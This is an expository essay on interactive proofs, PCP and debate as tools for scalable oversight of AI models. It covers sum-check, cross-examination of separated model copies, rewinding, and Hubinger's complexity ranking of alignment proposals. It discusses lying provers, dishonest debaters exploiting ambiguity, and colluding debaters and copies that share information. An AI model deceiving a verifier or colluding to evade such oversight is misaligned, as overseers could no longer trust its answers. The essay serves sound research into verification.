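Take the formula "x₁ or x₂" and the claim that exactly three of its four settings make it true. The verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. "x₁ or x₂" means that x₁ and x₂ are not both false, so it becomes

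f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

This equals 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 in the other three cases, so the claim is that the four values add up to 3. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. For example, −75 is the same as 22. Because 97 is prime, two different straight lines cross at most once, as they do on ordinary graph paper.

The honest prover leaves the first variable open, sums over the second, and sends the polynomial f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = X + (X + 1 − X) = X + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and sends it to the prover. At X = 5, X + 1 equals 6, so the prover is now committed to the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6.

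The prover backs this up by sending f(5, Y) = 5 + Y − 5Y = 5 − 4Y. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6 as required. The verifier picks a second random number, say 20. The prover's polynomial gives f(5, 20) = 5 − 80 = −75, which is 22 modulo 97. The verifier knows the formula for f, so it computes f(5, 20) = 5 + 20 − 100 itself, also gets 22, and accepts.

A prover that claims 4 instead of 3 cannot send X + 1, because 1 + 2 is not 4. It has to send some other line, such as 2X + 1.

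| Step | Honest prover, total 3 | Lying prover, total 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Value at the challenge 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4Y | 5 + Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Value at the challenge 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Verifier's own value of f(5, 20) | 22 | 22 |

The lying prover passes every check except the last, which it can pass only if the verifier picks a lucky challenge. Its first line crosses the true line at no more than one of the 97 possible challenges. If the verifier picks that one, the value carried into the next round is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise it must defend a false value in the next round, where again at most one challenge is lucky. Its chance of success is therefore at most 1/97 + 1/97 = 2/97, or about 2%.

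This bound depends on the prover not knowing the challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 44X + 77, whose values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 24 modulo 97. These add up to 101, which is 4 modulo 97, so the false total passes the first check. At 5 the polynomial equals 297, which is 6 modulo 97, the true value. The prover can then send the honest 5 − 4Y and pass every remaining check, so the false total is certain to be accepted even though only one of the two challenges was predictable.

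For a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each, the MIT notes prove that a false total passes the check with probability at most md/p, where p is the size of the number system (97 in the example). A larger p makes this risk negligible. With 100 switches and 400 rules of the kind in 3-SAT, multiplying the rules' polynomials gives one polynomial that equals 1 exactly when a setting obeys every rule. If p is a 128-bit prime, a false count passes with probability below 10^(−33).

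If the claimed count is zero, the protocol proves that no setting obeys all the rules. It takes 100 rounds of questions instead of a written list of about 10^30 lines.

Ordinary questioning is much weaker than sum-check. Someone whose million-step argument contains one false step can answer truthfully about all the others, so 100 random questions would find the false step only once in 10,000 attempts. In sum-check, by contrast, a prover who claims a false total must send a false polynomial, which is wrong at nearly every point, so nearly every challenge forces another false claim. The questions work because they concern inputs such as x₁ = 5, which is not a position that a switch can take. It is unclear what the corresponding questions would be for an argument in prose.

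The verifier must also be able to compute f at the end. The MIT notes illustrate this with x₁ + x₂ modulo 7. The prover switches to a false polynomial in the second round, and its numbers still add up correctly. The verifier catches the error only when it computes f and gets 1, while the prover's polynomial gives 5. A person who questions an AI model about a claim without an exact definition has no such final step. She can check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another, but consistent answers may still be false.

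The prover needs a great deal of computation. To find the first polynomial in the example with 100 switches, the obvious method adds up values over 2^99 settings of the other switches. Knowing that no setting obeys all the rules would not help much, because the polynomial is generally not zero when a switch is set to "5". A model might therefore have the right answer and still be unable to prove it this way. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* lists as an open question whether a prover much weaker than one that can count solutions could suffice for coNP.

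### From counting to IP = PSPACE

Babai wrote that account in 1990, just after the discoveries it describes. He recalls that interactive proofs had looked much weaker than PSPACE, and that he thought it plausible they did not even include coNP. Lund and his colleagues announced their protocol by email on December 13, 1989, and Adi Shamir emailed the full answer thirteen days later. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), the published version, shows that the proofs a verifier can check in polynomial time using randomness and interaction are exactly those a machine can generate with polynomial memory.

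One half of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. For any verifier, a machine with polynomial memory can work through all possible conversations one at a time, always choosing the prover's best reply, and so compute the highest probability that any prover can convince the verifier. Every problem with an interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE.

For the other half, Shamir needed a protocol for a problem that every problem in PSPACE reduces to. He used the problem of deciding whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that x₁ or x₂". Sum-check handles "there is" with a sum, and Shamir handled "for every" with a product. In the example, the sum over x₂ is X + 1 as before, and the product of its values at 0 and 1 is 1 × 2 = 2. A nonzero result means the statement is true. "For every x₁ and every x₂, x₁ or x₂" gives 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, so it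 is false.

The prover and verifier can then go through the variables as in sum-check, except that the verifier sometimes multiplies the two values instead of adding them. But each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 50 products the degree could reach 2^50, and the polynomial would be too long for the prover to write down. Shamir solved this by first rewriting the formula, renaming variables often enough that none passes through more than two "for every" quantifiers. The formula becomes longer, but the degree stays roughly proportional to the original length. The final value can still be enormous, so the prover begins by naming a prime that does not divide it, and both sides calculate modulo that prime.

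The theorem covers many questions about strategy, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game that ends within n² moves. A written strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, which is usually far too much to read. A verifier who plays badly can question the prover and become almost certain that a winning strategy exists. She needs the exact rules to do this, and she doesn't learn how to play the strategy.

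Nobody has proved that questioning a single prover adds anything to a written explanation. If NP = PSPACE, which theorists doubt but cannot rule out, every claim with an interactive proof would also have a short written certificate.

### Questioning separate copies

Questioning two provers that cannot communicate provably lets a verifier check more than a written explanation does. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced this arrangement in 1988. The provers work together, unlike the opponents in a debate, and may agree on any strategy beforehand, but during questioning each sees only its own questions. In January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two such provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, a result published in 1991. Since NP ≠ NEXP is a theorem, some of these claims have no short certificate.

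The map with 2^n countries shows why it helps to question two provers separately. Suppose a prover claims that three colours suffice when they don't. If the verifier asks for the colours of two neighbouring countries, a single prover can always name two different ones, because it never has to settle on a colouring of the whole map. But the verifier can also ask a second prover for the colour of one of those countries, without revealing which neighbour the first prover was asked about. To be sure of matching, both provers must follow the same fixed colouring, and every fixed three-colouring of this map gives some pair of neighbours the same colour.

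The offending border may be one of exponentially many, so asking about random borders would almost never find it. The actual protocol again uses polynomials to spread the error. The provers must extend their colouring to a polynomial that is linear in each variable. Babai explains that the verifier tests this by choosing random lines through the space of inputs and checking that the answers along each line change at a constant rate. Sum-check can then confirm that the total number of violations across the map is zero.

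All these questions go to the first prover. At the end, the verifier asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random, and rejects if the answers differ. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its answers amount to a fixed table, and the first prover risks being caught whenever it departs from that table. If it departs on one question out of 100, the verifier notices only 1% of the time, but after 1,000 independent repetitions, the chance of never noticing is about 0.004%. The method cannot verify claims outside NEXP, because the provers' strategies, written out in full, are an exponentially long certificate.

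A verifier can easily run two copies of an AI model and question them separately, as an interrogator would question two suspects. It does not matter if the copies think alike, because the theorem already allows for a shared plan. But the verifier must ensure that neither copy can learn what the other has been asked, whether through a shared file, a common memory or a hint in the wording of a question. Questioning copies this way is called *cross-examination*.

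In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) get the same effect from a single copy of the model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the second answer cannot depend on the first question. They prove that a rewindable prover is as useful as several separated provers. The guarantee fails if the model can write to storage outside the saved state. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices.

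### Reading a few bits of a proof

A fixed table of answers is in effect a very long written proof, of which the verifier reads only a few entries. In the early 1990s, theorists applied this idea to ordinary NP claims and proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises the theorem as showing that a prover can efficiently rewrite any NP witness so that a verifier can meaningfully test it by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

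Reading three bits of an ordinary witness would be almost useless. If a setting of 100 switches breaks one rule out of 400, a random look will probably miss the error. The prover therefore has to encode the witness so that any error spreads. One simple code represents two numbers a and b by the 97 values of aX + b modulo 97. Changing either number changes at least 96 of these values, so one random value is usually enough to tell two messages apart. The codes behind the PCP theorem also let the verifier read a few bits to test whether the encoded message satisfies all the rules.

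One such test catches a false proof only with some fixed probability. If that probability were 10%, a verifier running 200 tests would read 600 bits and miss a false proof less than once in a billion times. The number of bits doesn't depend on the length of the original witness, although the verifier still has to read the claim itself.

Reading three random sentences of an AI model's 300-page report is not enough to check it. For a spot check to work, the model would have to write its argument as a formal witness for an exactly defined claim, encode it, and finish the encoded proof before the verifier decided where to look. A model that made up each bit on request could fit every answer to the previous ones. A second prover can prevent this, as can rewinding the model.

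Systems in commercial use, notably in blockchains, rely on cryptography instead. The prover uses a hash function to compute a short digest of the encoded proof, which makes it impractical to change the proof later. The challenges usually come from the hash function too, so the prover doesn't need a live verifier. But this lets a cheating prover privately try many versions of a false proof until one gets challenges it can pass. According to Guan and colleagues, the default security level of a recent system called Flock is therefore set so that cheating takes around 2^128 attempts. When they used rewinding with the same underlying proof, the prover got only one attempt per run, so an error of about 2^(−42) was acceptable. Partly for this reason, their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's. The comparison used batches of a standard hash function, which is an exactly defined computation.

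### Provers with limited time

The theorems about IP and NEXP set no limit on the honest prover's running time. According to the MIT notes, Shamir's prover needs 2^(S log S) steps or more for a computation that uses S bits of memory. With only 1,000 bits, that is about 2^10,000 steps, too many for any AI model to carry out, even if the computation itself takes a second.

Sometimes the prover needs only the ability it claims to have. Babai considers a program that supposedly computes the permanent of any matrix. The protocol of Lund and his colleagues reduces a claim about one permanent to claims about permanents of smaller matrices, and the prover can produce every reply by computing a few more permanents. The program can therefore act as its own prover. A user who doubts one of its answers can check it by asking it for other permanents, without knowing how the program works.

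In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a much more general method. A *doubly efficient* interactive proof is one in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work still. Theirs applies to any computation by a circuit of logic gates with S gates and depth D, where the depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that must wait for one another. It requires the wiring to follow a simple rule. The MIT notes give these costs, where n is the length of the input and polylog(S) stands for some fixed power of log S:

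| | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Prover's time | Polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | O(n) + D · polylog(S) |
| Communication | D · polylog(S) |
| Rounds | D · polylog(S) |

The protocol starts at the output and works back through the circuit one layer at a time. A polynomial describes the values in each layer, and each value can be written as a sum over gates in the layer below. Sum-check therefore turns a claim about one layer into claims about the layer below at two points. The number of claims would double at every layer, so the verifier uses a trick that Babai describes in the protocol for permanents. It asks the prover for the polynomial along the line through both points and continues from one random point on that line. If either of the original claims was false, the new one almost certainly is too. The last claim is about the input's polynomial, which the verifier can evaluate without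 help because it has the input.

Suppose a circuit has S = 10^12 gates and a depth of D = 1,000. If polylog(S) were (log₂ S)², the verifier would need about 1.6 million steps in addition to reading the input. The saving shrinks as depth grows, and when every step of a computation depends on the one before, D is close to S and the verifier gains nothing. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found doubly efficient proofs for computations with limited memory, including deep ones.

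Running a neural network is a computation of this kind, but a trained network's weights follow no simple rule, so the verifier has to read them at least once. It can then reuse that work for many inputs. Guan and colleagues describe such preparation as standard practice. A customer could then check that a company ran the network it had promised rather than a cheaper one. The proof would show that this network gives this output for this input. Showing that the output is a good answer would require a definition of a good answer and a separate proof.

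Some researchers train models to supply that second proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the "self-proving models" of Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, which answer a question and then use an interactive proof to convince a verifier that the answer is correct. Soundness holds against any prover, as usual, but completeness is weaker because the model only has to succeed on typical questions. The method works for problems that already have an interactive proof.

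Many of the tasks that people want AI models to do depend instead on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and only human judgement can decide whether a passage is right. A verifier can't finish a sum-check on the claim that a contract protects the client, because no formula defines what that means. The natural remedy is to treat human judgement as an oracle that the computation can query, but IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can fail when the computation has access to an arbitrary oracle.

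## What does a second, opposing prover add?

An opposing prover has a reason to point out the weak step in the first prover's argument, which the first prover has no reason to reveal. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this incentive in training. Two AI models argue in front of a person, and each tries to expose the flaws in the other's argument.

### The rules of debate

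Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for instance the one who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, and a model would learn it by playing against itself many times, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can state its answer without a debate.

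Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. Neither has mentioned other arguments, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's pleasantly warm summers. The full case for the best answer is a tree of every argument and counterargument, which is far too large to read, but the debate follows only one branch, chosen by two players who are both trying to win.

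Unlike in a school debating contest, nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters may give the same answer. A debater also wins by refuting just one of the opponent's claims, which keeps the debate to one branch. All of this depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their theorem concerns an idealised game with perfect players.

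### Alternating moves

Take three switches, x, y and z, and three rules:

(1) x ∨ y; (2) y ∨ z; (3) ¬y ∨ ¬z.

Rules 2 and 3 together require exactly one of y and z to be on. The claim ∃x ∀y ∃z means that x can be set so that, for every setting of y, some setting of z satisfies all three rules.

Alice defends the claim, so she makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the "for all" moves. She sets x, he sets y, she sets z, and then the judge checks the rules. Alice can always win by turning x on and then setting z to the opposite of y, so the claim is true. If she started with x off, Bob could turn y off and break rule 1.

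The order of the moves matters. If the claim were ∃x ∃z ∀y, Alice would have to set z before Bob set y. Bob could then set y equal to z, which would break rule 2 or rule 3, so this claim is false. In general, such a formula is true exactly when the player who makes the "there is" moves can force a win.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H and give the debaters unlimited computing power. With no moves, H answers the question alone, which gives the class P. If Alice makes one move, her statement is a witness and the class is NP. If Bob may reply, H can settle claims of the form "there is an x such that for all y", which make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A debate with n moves reaches level n. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE.

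A second prover helps even with a single reply. Nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that a social network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, and asking one prover a handful of questions is probably not enough to check it either. In a debate, Bob has to name such a group or lose. Theorists believe that each further move in a debate lets the judge settle more kinds of question, whereas any fixed number of rounds with a single prover reduces to two.

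Over polynomially many rounds, though, debate reaches the same class as questioning one prover, PSPACE. It can't go further because, as before, a machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation.

The opponent makes the judge's job simpler. The judge tosses no coins and needs no polynomials, since she only has to check how one line of argument ends. But her guarantee is weaker. Soundness in an interactive proof holds against every prover, while a false claim in a debate is sure to lose only if the opponent finds the winning replies. If Bob plays badly or secretly helps Alice, a false claim can win, and the judge may not notice.

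The mathematics is much older than the proposal. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied a machine with two kinds of branching step. An "existential" step accepts if at least one branch accepts, and a "universal" step accepts only if all of them do. They proved that the problems such machines can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. They also related machines with a limited number of alternations to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues could therefore write their proof in two sentences, relying on a textbook theorem. Their contribution was to interpret H as a person and the two players as AI models in training.

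### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting the primes below 2^n to show how a debate narrows down a disagreement. Testing whether one number is prime is quick, but the best counting method they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps.

Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one of them is false. Bob challenges a false one, Alice splits that half again, and so on.

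| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–63 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 49 |

After six challenges, Alice is committed to the claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that 49 is 7 × 7 and declares Bob the winner. For the primes below 2^200, the debate would take 200 challenges, while the counting method would take about 10^30 steps.

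The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. This version works only if the simulation involves no randomness.

Bob needs to know the true counts, or at least which of Alice's counts is false. If he guessed, he would have to be right six times in a row, which has a probability of 1/64. For the primes below 2^200, the probability would be about 10^(−60), so Alice could lie with almost no risk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the original framework assumes the honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps.

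Some questions also need more moves than the judge has time for. Irving and colleagues want honest debaters to be able to say so and defend that claim. In a debate limited to 100 moves, for example, Alice may claim that a certain board game will take too long to settle. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If the game isn't over after 100 moves, Alice has successfully defended her claim.

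### Competing provers and private questions

In the 2018 game, both debaters see everything said. Complexity theorists had already studied a version in which the judge talks to each prover privately. Kol and Raz trace this model to Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014). In 1997 Feige and Joe Kilian proved that games with one round of private questions to two competing provers can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. They also showed that games with polynomially many rounds can decide all problems in EXP. Koller and Megiddo proved that such games can decide no problems outside EXP, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*.

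Privacy seems to explain the difference between the two classes. If the judge's coin tosses are public, these games can decide only problems in PSPACE, according to the catalogue entry *Class Description*.

A second prover can also reduce communication. The doubly efficient proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes D · polylog(S) rounds for a circuit with S gates and depth D. Kol and Raz combined this proof with Feige and Kilian's method in a setting where a customer hires two competing cloud companies, at least one of them honest. The customer can check the result in one round with D · polylog(S) bits, or in at most about log D rounds with polylog(S) bits in total. The honest company's work remains polynomial in S.

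The judge does not have to read the whole debate either. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved a counterpart of the PCP theorem for debates. A judge who tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

### Cross-examination

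In 2019 a team at OpenAI tried out debates between people on physics puzzles. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using ambiguous words. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The iceberg displaces more water only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, but the overflow follows only if the term includes the air. The debater could switch between these readings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

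One clarifying question would settle this case, but defining a harder concept precisely may take more text than the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues describe a mathematical counterpart, a computation that takes 2^n steps and uses more memory than the whole debate could record. Alice makes a false claim about the result. When she has to state what the memory contains halfway through the computation, she can only describe it vaguely. Bob can still force a specific answer in the first round. Only one halfway state follows from the start, and only one other leads to the false result, so he can ask Alice for a bit in which the two states differ. Her answer will make one half of the computation false, and he can challenge that half.

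After two or more moves, Alice and Bob are disputing a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end Alice has described vaguely. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if no reading of the middle fits both. In that case, Bob can no longer find the faulty half with a feasible number of questions.

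Barnes and colleagues address this by letting Bob question copies of Alice from earlier in the debate. A copy doesn't know what has happened since then or what Bob has asked the other copies. Bob questions the copies out of the judge's sight and shows the judge only the answers he wants to use.

The map with 2^n countries, used earlier for cooperating provers, shows why this helps. Suppose Alice claims that three colours suffice when they don't. Nobody could write out a colouring of the whole map, but Bob can ask a fresh copy of Alice for the colour of any country. If the copies always give the same answer for the same country, their answers define a fixed colouring, in which some pair of neighbours must share a colour. Bob works out which pair, asks a fresh copy about each country and shows the judge the answers.

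The copies could instead choose colours at random. Bob then asks many of them the same question. If each copy colours a country red half the time and blue the other half, 20 copies would all agree only about once in 500,000 attempts, so Bob can almost certainly show the judge a contradiction. If three colours are enough, the copies of an honest Alice all follow the same valid colouring, so Bob can't find a contradiction.

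With cooperating provers, the verifier needed polynomials to detect the bad border. In a debate with cross-examination, Bob finds it for her, so she only has to compare two colours.

Barnes and colleagues describe the same idea for the long computation. Bob asks the copies for single bits of the memory at different moments, which commits Alice to a complete record of the computation. He can then narrow the dispute to one step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. Debate with cross-examination therefore reaches NEXP. Theorists believe NEXP is larger than PSPACE but have not proved it, so the advantage over plain debate is also a conjecture.

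Bob has to predict what the copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume he can because he and Alice are copies of the same model and so know the same things. A reader objected in the comments that two copies could spend their effort on different things. For example, someone racing a copy of himself to solve separate puzzles would learn nothing about the other's puzzle. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal activity as well as their weights, which would make them more like one model consulted twice, though nobody knew whether anything of this kind would work.

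Training may also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues compare cross-examination to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, but they can't coordinate in secret. All four players are copies of each other, so any rule that lets a player predict her teammate also lets the other team predict them both. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players use, at least one player would gain by switching. In that case, training would have nothing stable to converge to.

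### Hubinger's ranking

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (July 2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended this kind of analysis to other proposals for supervising AI models. The paper treats the person as a polynomial-time procedure that can consult the model during training. A proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the person can give feedback that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A model is optimal if it does as well as possible by the measure used in training, however much computation that takes.

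His corrected list is as follows.

| Class | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Imitative amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

In *imitative amplification*, the model learns to imitate a person who can question the model. *Approval-based amplification* trains the model on the person's approval of its answers. *Recursive reward modelling* uses models to help the person evaluate another model's behaviour. In *market making*, one model predicts what the person will conclude, and a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction. This continues until no argument changes it.

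A *pointer* is a reference to a text of any length, and the person reads only small parts of that text. R is the class of all problems that a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory.

Hubinger had first placed both kinds of amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE. In that proof, each question to the model contained the entire memory of a computation, so the memory had to be short enough for a person to read. A commenter sketched a better strategy, in which each question is about one memory cell.

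Suppose the person has to say what a certain cell contains after step t. She asks the model about a few cells after step t − 1 and applies the machine's rule. Even if there are exponentially many cells and steps, the number of any one cell or step is short enough to write down. An optimal model gives the same answers as the person who consults it. The person knows the starting contents, so the model is right about step 0, therefore about step 1, and so on up to the last step. Hubinger agreed, and had been working on a similar proof. Within a week he moved the three proposals up to EXP.

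### What a larger class is worth

Irving and colleagues argue that if feedback from a polynomial-time judge can produce correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, then in principle the feedback does not limit the model. They call their complexity arguments "analogies only", though, and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. Hubinger similarly treats complexity classes as a rough guide to how far beyond human ability a method could go. Irving has since added that people are unreliable, and that a method that reaches a higher class should, other things being equal, help them more in noticing problems.

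A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that the arguments for the safety of debate concern optimal debaters, so they don't show that the models people actually train are safe. An optimal debater would have to solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently. If P ≠ PSPACE, nobody can build such a machine, and trained models will not be optimal debaters. The commenter also asked whether learning that a method could solve a very large class of problems might be bad news. The larger the class, the further any real model must fall short of the optimum that the safety arguments assume.

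Another commenter replied that P only stands for whatever the judge can do. The first premise would then be that nobody can build a machine that solves problems the judge can't, which is much less plausible. This reply saves the comparison, but once P no longer means polynomial time, the theorems don't apply and only the general pattern of their proofs carries over.

P is a poor match for human ability in any case. A person can solve a logical formula with fewer than ten rules, even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. Another reader noted that a problem belongs to P if a fast method exists, even if nobody has found it. An AI model might help with such a problem just by finding the method.

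Hubinger conceded that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones. He thought a proposal would need further guarantees for models that aren't optimal, but he didn't count this against it. One of his defenders compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm converges given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody meets those conditions, but the defender still has more confidence in an algorithm derived from one with such a proof.

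The judge is idealised as well. The theorem provides a different suitable judge for each problem in PSPACE. For the debate about primes, somebody had to decide in advance that the judge would add up Alice's counts and test the last number. Nobody has written such a procedure for judging whether a government policy is wise. Irving and colleagues hope that one person with general instructions can replace all these judges. They infer from the theorem that debate works if the judge is good enough, but leave open whether people are good enough judges.

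A model with a deterministic judge, which always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, also leaves out chance in the verdict. Irving has pointed out that a losing debater may gamble on a lie, since a human judge might believe it. We can't use such a model to learn which forms of debate encourage these gambles.

Some of the proofs resemble real oversight more than others. One commenter found the proof for debate more convincing than the proofs for other proposals because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also why one might expect debate to reward honesty in practice. The proofs for amplification and market making have a person simulate a computer one step at a time, and nobody plans to use the methods that way. A designer may therefore learn more from how a proof works than from the class it reaches. Irving also doubts that R is the right class for market making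 once practical obstacles are considered.

Complexity classes are more useful for ruling designs out. If a method can't go beyond NP even with perfect models, better training won't let it certify more than a single written explanation could. But ruling a method out this way requires a proven upper bound on what it can do. Plain debate has one, PSPACE, but Hubinger's list gives only lower bounds. So a proposal may rank low because nobody has found a better proof yet, as amplification did until a commenter changed the questions.

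## Why does reliance on human judgement undo most of the classical theorems?

Suppose an AI model drafts a contract with 200 clauses and claims that the contract is fair to both sides. A program could split the claim into questions, such as "Is clause 17 fair?" and "Does clause 17 conflict with clause 90?", and combine the answers. Since no formula defines fairness, the answers have to come from an oracle, which in this case is a lawyer.

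The program is D, the lawyer is f and the contract is x. The claim is that D^f(x) = 1, meaning D accepts x when f answers its questions. The prover and the verifier may both question f, and the verifier wants to settle the claim with far fewer questions than D asks. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses the same model for a physician who judges whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and for a laboratory test of whether a molecule binds to its target.

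Most of the classical theorems do not *relativize*. A theorem relativizes if it remains true whenever all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A relativizing theorem about verifiers would hold whether the oracle was a lawyer, a physician or a laboratory test, and nobody would need to know how the oracle worked.

### Where sum-check breaks

Suppose the contract has two optional clauses. Let x₁ be 1 if the contract includes the first clause and 0 otherwise, and define x₂ the same way for the second. Let J(x₁, x₂) be 1 if the lawyer finds that version fair and 0 otherwise. The prover correctly claims that exactly three of the four versions are fair. Only the version with neither clause is unfair.

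J then has the same values as "x₁ or x₂", the formula used earlier to illustrate sum-check. The honest prover sends the same polynomials, X + 1 and 5 − 4Y, and if the verifier picks the same challenges, 5 and 20, it must confirm at the end that J(5, 20) is 22 modulo 97. The verifier no longer has a formula to put 5 and 20 into, and it can't ask the lawyer, because a contract either includes a clause or doesn't. If the lawyer made up numbers for such questions, they would be very unlikely to fit a polynomial.

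The value J(5, 20) does exist. Exactly one polynomial that is linear in each variable agrees with the lawyer's four verdicts, and modulo 97 it gives

J(5, 20) = 76·J(0, 0) + 17·J(0, 1) + 2·J(1, 0) + 3·J(1, 1).

With the verdicts 0, 1, 1 and 1, this comes to 22. None of the coefficients is zero, so the verifier needs all four verdicts to compute it. With 100 optional clauses, the verifier would need 2^100 verdicts, and anyone who had those could count the fair versions without a prover.

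In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues trace the problem to a property of ordinary computation they call coherence. At each step, an ordinary machine changes only a few symbols, and each change depends only on nearby symbols. A short list of local rules therefore describes the whole computation, and theorists can turn those rules into polynomials. An oracle's answer depends on the entire question, and no local rule connects the question to the answer.

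### Which theorems survive

In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP claims have no interactive proof. Theorists took this as a sign that the same was true without the oracle. A year later, Fortnow and his colleagues used sum-check to show that it was not.

The failure occurs for almost all oracles, not just one contrived example. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP does not equal PSPACE, with probability 1, relative to an oracle whose answers are random. Their argument considers the claim that the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of all possible n-bit questions, which a machine with polynomial memory can check by going through the questions one at a time.

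When n = 100, there are about 10^30 questions, so if a verifier asks a million of them, there is some question q that it asks with a probability of at most about 10^(−24). If the claim was true, reversing the oracle's answer to q makes it false. A prover can still send the same messages as before, and the verifier will almost never ask q. If it accepted the true claim with probability 2/3, it accepts the false one with almost the same probability, so it isn't sound.

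Chang and colleagues report that the theorem about two separated provers and NEXP fails in the same way. Hartmanis and colleagues state that a version of the PCP theorem also fails relative to a random oracle. In 1994, Fortnow constructed an oracle for which the PCP theorem fails even if the verifier may read far more of the proof. With that oracle, for any fixed k, some NP claims have no proof that a polynomial-time verifier can test by reading n^k bits.

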